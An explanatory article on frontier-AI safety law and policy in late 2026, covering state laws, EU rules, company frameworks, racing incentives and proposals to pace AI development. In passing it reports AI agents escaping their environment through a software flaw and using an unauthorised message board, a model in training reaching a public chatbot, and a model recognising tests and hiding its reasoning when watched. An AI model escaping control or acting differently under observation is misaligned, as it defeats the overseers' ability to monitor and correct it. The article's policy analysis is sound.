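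**New York.** Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after industry pressure had weakened the requirements the legislature approved. The legislature's version would have prohibited a company from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have found a release too dangerous even if the company's own framework allowed it. Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It closely follows California's law but requires slightly more, as a company must describe its approach "in detail" and file an ownership statement. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law.

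**Illinois.** SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Much of its wording again comes from California's law. It adds an important requirement for a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states has, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
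| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Training computation | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue for full duties | No minimum | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
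| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the three state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major frontier developer. Only a handful of today's models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the law firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

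### The company sets the bar

The central clause in SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company approaches

> "Defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer"

to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois copied this wording. None of the three states sets a minimum standard for the thresholds.

There is a good argument for leaving this to the companies. Illinois legislators finished work on SB 315 on 29 May 2026, and its framework requirement starts 19 months later. If the tasks AI can do keep doubling in length every four months, they will be about 27 times as long by then. A particular test written into the law would probably be useless before the requirement took effect. Developers also know more about their models than legislators do, and they disagree about what to measure. If the law had fixed OpenAI's list of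 dangerous capabilities in 2025, other companies would have had less reason to develop a threshold for manipulation or stealth.

Suppose the invented developer from the start, whose model scored 78 percent on laboratory problems against a warning level of 70, had written into its framework that a score above 70 requires a classifier before release. If it released the model without one, it would be violating its framework, and California could fine it. The drawback is that a company can weaken its own requirements. When a large developer materially changes its framework, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

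But suppose the company raises the level to 85 on 1 March and releases the model on 2 March, so that it complies with its framework. It has until 31 March to publish the change, and by then customers will have been using the model for four weeks. A reader might notice the change sooner, because the company would have to summarise its risk assessment when it released the model. The company also couldn't lie about its reasons. But if it honestly explained that it now considered the old level too cautious, the state would have no obvious way to object.

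This also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards is harder to break, and harder to prove broken, than a promise to add a classifier at 70 percent. Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI's voluntary framework left too much to judgement, and a threat of fines could make that problem worse.

Even so, the laws prohibit some things that companies have been accused of. Stein-Perlman said OpenAI ignored its first framework's promise of third-party audits. If a large developer ignored such a promise in its legally required framework today, California could fine it. To drop the promise lawfully, the company would have to delete it publicly and explain why. That would be embarrassing, and people who had relied on the promise would at least know it was gone.

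European regulators have more power than American ones to challenge a company's judgment. A developer still proposes its own risk levels under the code, but the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk doesn't depend on how the company words its framework. The European Commission can ask for more safeguards and can ultimately restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The EU's approach will be considerably stricter than the American one if the Commission uses these powers, but otherwise the two may differ only in the paperwork they require.

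### What an auditor can check

The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own safety rules, which OpenAI's embedded assessors don't do. From 2028, every large developer will need an independent auditor to check this each year. According to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), this shifts regulation from having companies document their risk management to having them demonstrate that it works as intended.

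The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets fairly strict conditions for audits. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and to any other material the auditor reasonably needs. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

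An auditor could catch a failure like the missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms, if the company had promised them in its framework. But the auditor's main task is to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. If the invented company had raised its warning level to 85 percent and followed that rule perfectly, it should pass. The auditor can recommend improvements to how the company ensures compliance, but the law doesn't require anyone to assess whether 85 percent was a sensible level.

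Employees may notice such a change first. Illinois and California protect staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, while New York's law has no such protection. Illinois also requires large developers to let these staff report concerns anonymously and to update them monthly on the investigation.

### Are the fines large enough to matter?

Probably not by themselves. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to comply with its own framework, under the clause reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that much in about 26 minutes:

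*$1 million ÷ ($20 billion ÷ 8,760 hours) ≈ 0.44 hours*

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of $3 million for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois equals about 79 minutes of revenue. If the company expected a one-week delay to cost it $50 million, it would save money by breaking its framework and paying the fine. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million, which is much harder to treat as a cost of doing business.

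The state laws may deter companies in other ways. An official finding that a developer broke its safety promises would alarm customers and, if the company is publicly traded, investors. It would also give journalists and legislators firmer evidence than a critic's accusation. But only the state attorneys general can seek these fines, and the New York and Illinois laws explicitly create no right for private citizens to sue.

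No regulator appears to have fined a developer under any of these laws by early December 2026, but that is weak evidence about how well companies are complying. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and the European Commission only gained its power to fine these developers in August. California's law has been in force for 11 months, but reports of safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. The public should learn a little more after 1 January 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

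### A separate set of documents

The companies could have submitted their existing frameworks. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a second document for the regulators.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the new framework would apply relevant parts of its older Preparedness Framework to "specific regulatory obligations", while the Preparedness Framework would also cover practices that go beyond the law. The new document is OpenAI's official framework in California and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU code.

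| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Harmful manipulation | Left to other policies | Covered, but still exploratory |
| Loss of control | Research Categories without thresholds | Three levels, mostly exploratory |
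| AI self-improvement | Its own High and Critical thresholds | Part of loss of control |
| Internal use | Covers much more capable internal agents, with safeguards against misalignment at a High cyber rating | Covered "in some cases" |
| Development | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit promise to halt |

An attack that killed 200 people would fall far below OpenAI's own definition of severe harm but well above the legal one. The legal document also covers more subjects and sets levels for loss of control. A model reaches the middle level if it does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI doesn't attach a particular safeguard to that level, so it is hard to tell what would happen if a model reached it.

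The document also creates duties that continue after release. OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models, and must review the framework at least once a year. If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the EU code, it must write a plan to fix this. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks for European purposes.

OpenAI's strictest promises are in its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. California can fine a company for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", but OpenAI has told the state that its framework is a separate document. If OpenAI continued developing a Critical model without adequate safeguards, it would break the Preparedness Framework but perhaps not the law. The legal document does, however, refer readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI approves deployments. The law also bans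 developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so OpenAI couldn't safely claim to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It is broader in one way than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no cyber threshold. But Anthropic keeps its Roadmap and its conditional promises to delay in the voluntary policy. In February 2026, nearly two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its older commitment to pause. The change probably didn't affect its legal duties.

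Having two documents is defensible, because a company that could be fined for any missed goal would set easier goals. Anthropic's Roadmap would be much less useful if lawyers had to make sure that every target was achievable. But people may wrongly assume that a law requiring companies to follow their frameworks also covers the promises they have heard companies make.

### Models that never leave the building

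The difference matters most for internal deployment. The state laws require a large developer's framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Every three months, the company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks. In California the company can choose another reasonable schedule itself, but in New York the state's office has to agree to it, according to the text published by the New York State Senate.

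OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers released models, and it covers internal models "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. California asks companies to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general, which looks broader. For example, an employee might use an unreleased model to plan an attack without the model evading oversight. OpenAI may think that risk is too small to need separate treatment, but the framework doesn't explain the choice.

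EU duties depend mainly on a developer putting a model on the market. A company should consider risks during development too, but if it keeps a powerful model entirely to itself, European regulators may never receive a report on it. This could happen with models like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release.

The Hugging Face attack, which involved a model OpenAI never meant to release, shows how much can happen before these duties apply. In all three states, a "critical safety incident" means one of four things:

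1. Someone gains access to the model weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to undermine its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

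Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion, so only the fourth could plausibly apply. The agents got out through a software flaw and used an unauthorised message board. A lawyer for the state could call that deception and add that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, not trying to provoke an escape. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that exploiting a flaw isn't the same as deceiving the company. So the most serious known incident of 2026 quite possibly didn't legally require a report. If OpenAI did report it to California, the report would be confidential.

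A rule that requires reports only after injuries will leave most of the useful warnings unreported. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, and the escapes at OpenAI were near misses. The September escape, in which a model in training reached a public chatbot, would be even harder to fit into the definition.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that nobody can enforce it in court.

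Like the Seoul commitments, the accord relies on the companies' word, but it focuses more on how they check themselves. It has already had some effect, since OpenAI presented its agreements with four outside assessors partly as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. The accord could also lead to audits like those Illinois requires more than a year sooner. But Illinois bars a company from having a financial stake in its auditor and requires it to publish the auditor's report. If the accord's auditors work under looser terms, their audits will be a poor substitute for the ones in Illinois.

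### Who should make the rules?

Supporters of a single national law argue that differing state rules would slow American companies and let one large state regulate the whole country. Opponents worry that Congress would cancel the state laws and put little or nothing in their place. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked for a proposal for a federal law to override them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

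The complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork is weaker for these three. They define a frontier model and a catastrophic risk in almost the same words. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit will have done most of what California and New York require. It would still deal with three agencies and pay fees to two of them, but that is a small burden for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

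The three states have also prepared for a federal law. Each lets a developer comply with designated federal rules instead of some or all of the state's own, provided that the federal rules on reporting incidents are about as strict or stricter. Illinois also requires that the federal rules include an equivalent independent audit. The White House Accord probably wouldn't qualify in any of the three states, because its reported terms don't include a duty to report incidents.

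Some proposals in Congress go further than the state laws. A bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to put advanced models through a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The government would then have its own evidence about whether a model was dangerous, and a company couldn't avoid a bad result by rewriting its framework. The programme would have to keep up with models that change every few months and hire the same skilled people that the companies are trying to hire.

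OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules, and Amodei has published principles for a federal law. The companies' support makes some federal law more likely, but they would also gain from one that overrode state laws and let them keep setting their own thresholds. A federal law that overrode the state laws would fix their main weakness if it set minimum thresholds. If it only required companies to publish a framework, that weakness would remain and the Illinois audit requirement would be lost.

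## Can developers hold back while rivals press ahead?

The state laws let a company rewrite its own framework, and competition gives it a reason to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their policies to account for what rivals do. In autumn 2026, leaders of both companies proposed limits that would apply to every frontier developer.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower in every category. One category was persuasion, so the framework could have delayed the release of a model that was too persuasive. Version 2 removed that obstacle by leaving persuasion to OpenAI's other policies.

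Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) treats this as a sign that companies have written competition into their own rules. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, announce the change publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

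That last condition would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If a rival's safeguards stopped 50 percent of attackers and OpenAI's stopped 95 percent, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60 percent and still meet the condition. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that one. However, the company can't use the clause secretly without breaking its policy, and it doesn't appear to have used it so far.

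Anthropic also wrote in a footnote to its older policy that it might lower its safeguards if a careless competitor reached a dangerous capability first. It would then have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. The February 2026 rewrite made this exception the norm, since all its promises to delay depend on what rivals do.

Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise. In 2023 it said it would define its ASL-4 protections by the time it reached ASL-3. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, when the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it had described the capabilities that would call for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

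Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon after that revision, has defended revising such policies. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared early safety commitments to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version released to find its flaws. He thought AI was moving too fast to wait for rigorous risk management, which might take decades of research to develop. He suggested that critics pay less attention to the lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions.

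This is a good reason to replace a bad test or a rigid list of controls, which was part of what Anthropic did, but a worse reason to drop a promise to stop. Such a promise is useful only if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic's main reason for dropping it was that stopping alone would let less careful companies set the pace. That could well be true, but Anthropic could have foreseen it just as easily in 2023.

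By Karnofsky's standard, the rewrite resolved one open question, since everyone now knows that Anthropic doesn't promise to stop while a careless rival is close behind. Critics doubt that its conditional promises are worth much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic's first pledge to slow down if every rival did the same "never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. Whether that is right depends on what the rivals stand to gain.

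### When would two companies hold back?

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to hold back or press ahead. In each cell of this invented example, the first number shows how good the result is for A and the second how good it is for B.

| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A presses ahead** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A would rather hold back too (4 against 3), because a slower pace makes a disaster less likely. If B presses ahead, A would rather do the same (2 against 0), because it would otherwise lose its customers and still face the danger. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If *q* is the probability A gives to B holding back, A should hold back when

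*4q > 3q + 2(1 − q)*

which means that *q* must be above two thirds. Trusted measurement can be enough here. If an outside evaluator shows each company that the other has really slowed down, both will want to continue, and nobody needs to threaten them.

Now suppose that pressing ahead alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would take most of the market. A then does better by pressing ahead whatever B does, and so does B. They both end up with 2, although they could both have had 4. Measurement alone doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because even if A can verify that B is holding back, A still gains by pressing ahead.

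The companies would need enforcement to keep them from cheating. A company gains 1 point by cheating while its rival holds back, so if a regulator catches half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 2 points to deter them. The state fines, which equal minutes of a large company's revenue, are probably far too small.

Companies that expect to compete for a long time can sometimes enforce a deal to hold back themselves. If company A cheats, it gains 1 point now, but company B stops cooperating and A loses 2 points in every later round. In this example, A comes out ahead by cheating only if the chance of another round is below one in three. Recursive self-improvement could undermine this kind of deal, because a company might believe that the first to achieve it will win for good.

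Having more companies also makes agreement harder. Suppose A has four rivals, each with an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, and that one defector is enough to spoil the deal. The chance that all four hold back is

*0.9^4 ≈ 66%*

which is just short of the two thirds that A needs.

It is hard to know whether the real companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter about the "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. In the letter, which Zvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Das reported that, since at least November 2025, OpenAI had wanted frontier companies to agree on ways to reduce race dynamics. In its essay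 of 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. A company in an assurance game would make that complaint, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to make it.

Leaders and followers may face different payoffs. A company that is behind has more to gain from pressing ahead while the others wait, and one such company might be enough to make the leaders give up waiting. Payoffs also depend on beliefs about danger, since a company that expects the winner to lose control of its AI would not value winning at 5.

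### Perplexity as a common measure

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a number that companies could use to compare their progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* contains his argument and, unusually, the company's own scores.

Log-perplexity is the logarithm of perplexity, the score that OpenAI wants to use for its thresholds. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to each correct token, so a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0. If a model assigned probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent to the three tokens of a text, their product is 10 percent. The log-perplexity is then −ln(0.1)/3, or about 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15.

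OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft then tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data. The last two columns below assume that both companies use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token (geometric mean) |
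| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | About 50% |

Pachocki argues that each of these seemingly small steps brought abilities nobody had predicted. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year before a model at about 0.76 began producing one important result after another. He thinks something similar could happen in 2027 with research on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of data. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

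He also likes perplexity because it stays useful as models improve. Most of the tests people used for GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, while OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years. Perplexity also measures progress the same way whether people or AI did the research, which would avoid METR's difficulty in working out how much of Anthropic's progress came from AI.

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as developing a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. A successor seems necessary because, according to Rodriguez, testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

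Eight days later, Altman and Brockman went further in an essay. They argued that people might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if developers had aligned it perfectly. They therefore want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Microsoft could compare itself with OpenAI because it had access to OpenAI's test data and splits text into tokens in the same way. Most companies can't do this. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text. The first company's software divides the text into 250 tokens and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.80. The second company's software makes 200 longer tokens and its model scores 1.00. The first looks clearly better, but the total surprise is the same:

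*250 × 0.80 = 200 × 1.00 = 200*

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested using bits per byte, which divides the total by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Both models then score about 0.29. Companies would still need to agree on the text, since a model trained mostly on code will do better on code. They would also need to keep the text out of their training data, which is hard to guarantee when many companies share it.

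More seriously, perplexity doesn't measure anything a developer adds after pretraining. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed a far more capable model. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity. He also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that smaller improvements may produce larger jumps in ability as models approach it.

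A limit on perplexity would also give companies a reason to make their models look worse than they are, because a low score would mean stopping. They have little reason to do so now, since they want low perplexity. An outsider would have to run the test on the final pretrained model and check that the company hadn't handed over a weaker one.

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman had partly answered this criticism in advance by calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). For now, the proposal addresses the assurance game, in which developers would hold back if they expected their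 rivals to do the same, but not the prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by pressing ahead whatever its rivals do.

Publishing the scores was still useful. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for many kinds of limit and hoped other companies would follow. Zvi asked Anthropic to publish its own scores, or at least name an alternative. He accepts that Anthropic may have a legal reason to wait, because restrictions on what it can say after its share sale last until 14 December.

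### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November deals more directly with enforcement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarise the five principles he proposes for a US law on frontier developers:

1. Risk assessments: companies would assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
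2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would give outside assessors roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit: companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
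5. Pacing: regulators could block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

In terms of the two games, embedded evaluators would provide the measurement, and the power to block a model would provide the enforcement. Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that broke the rules could endanger the public. He also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants careless companies to remain open to lawsuits even if they comply with it. This would avoid what supporters of the state laws fear most.

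Like OpenAI's proposal, his fifth principle gives no numerical thresholds; he leaves those to an agency. Even the first three principles might achieve little if companies did only what the law required. Zvi supports them but can't see how to write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta couldn't satisfy with a useless document. Anthropic's separate framework for California adds to his doubts.

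The AI Futures Project also supports the first three principles but disagrees with the fifth. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. With a cap, inspectors could count chips instead of arguing about whether a model is safe enough. But a METR employee posting in a personal capacity as Tenobrus thinks perplexity is a better basis for limits than computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. A cap on research might slow those efficiency gains too, because researchers need computing power to find them, but it wouldn't stop them.

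### What would a wait achieve?

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It is meant to stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next, and to give people time to study the new model. If each generation needed the one before and AI did all the other work instantly, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26.

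A wait would slow progress less than this suggests, because developers can keep using the older model in the meantime. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These medians are highly uncertain and assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by making many small upgrades.

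Anthropic has begun a 14-day trial of its own. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Lifland thinks this would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the acceleration.

The company also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. It says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has paused the general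 release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling the six-week training delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, since six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, but researchers keep working during the delay, so the next training run may start with better methods and catch up. The main benefit is probably the security work that staff complete before there is a more valuable model to steal.

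### Can outsiders tell who has slowed down?

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the original November date. The blog Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about the 14-day trial, in which Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. It compares the trial to the written rules its writer gives his coding agents, and reports that one agent twice ignored an instruction in capital letters. It also notes that Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, and that its shares rose about 7 percent on the day the delay made headlines. But it acknowledges that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay.

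The trial would be easier to verify than the delay. An embedded evaluator could check records of which model did which work over the two weeks and review a sample of the supposed safety work. Nobody can check the delay this way, because the original launch date existed only in the company's plans, but an evaluator who was already there could confirm the next delay.

Anthropic also hasn't promised to continue any of these measures, which Amodei presents as experiments. As Zvi points out, the company told investors in its share prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would have good reason to take that sentence into account.

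Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have slowed down. Its head, Demis Hassabis, supported Amodei's first essay in September, according to Alberto. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a collection of mostly hostile reactions to Amodei's second essay, counts four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the latest on 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". The four models could share most of their training, so frequent releases don't prove that Google is training faster or taking fewer precautions. But outsiders can't rule out either, and such doubt makes holding back harder in an assurance game.

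Others object to who would enforce the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in the same collection that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but not the officials who could switch it off. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to comply with will protect those companies from competition. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, had already accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that the company's leaders were sincere.

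A sincere company can still support a bad law, so sincerity doesn't resolve Le Pogam's objection. Amodei partly answers it by arguing that decisions to block a model should follow a well-defined procedure, so that officials can't act arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland expects "many huge problems" with giving the government this power, but still prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

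### China and the case for a pause

Even a well-enforced American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. He wants to protect that lead by restricting exports of chips and limiting China's remote access to data centres. By Lifland's estimates, the 60- to 90-day wait would set the US back by at most about five months, so it could probably stay ahead even if China did not wait too.

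The AI Futures Project thinks this is far too little time. Lifland believes it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. No plausible American lead is that long, so he thinks the US probably needs a deal with China. He wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

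In an assurance game, it makes sense to pause first because doing so makes the other side more confident that you will hold back. But pausing gives up part of the lead. If the US were nine months ahead and paused for six months of talks while Chinese companies kept going at full speed, it might resume with a lead of only three months. Zvi thinks the real lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if American companies stopped. If he is right, a pause would be less risky than this example suggests.

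Amodei rejects a pause, and neither government has shown much interest in one. President Trump answered Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reported. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert raised a practical difficulty with any deal, arguing in *ModelTalk* (Schneider, Lambert and Sun) that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. A complete halt to large training runs might be easier to verify than a slower pace, because inspectors would only need to detect whether a run was happening.

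Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing down could also delay new cures and cheap robotic labour. They favour preparing now, with policies that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Rodriguez answers that people could keep using today's models during a pause, and are far from using them fully. Continued use would reduce the loss but not eliminate it, because some of the cures might need better models.

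Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who previously led safety at the US government's main AI agency, has moved closer to the AI Futures Project's view. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In November he said, in a personal capacity, that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more later. This argument for acting early is stronger than any single forecast, because a company or government that has never practised stopping may not manage it in an emergency.

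The US and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline could help them respond to an accident, but it doesn't measure what either side is building or require anyone to stop.
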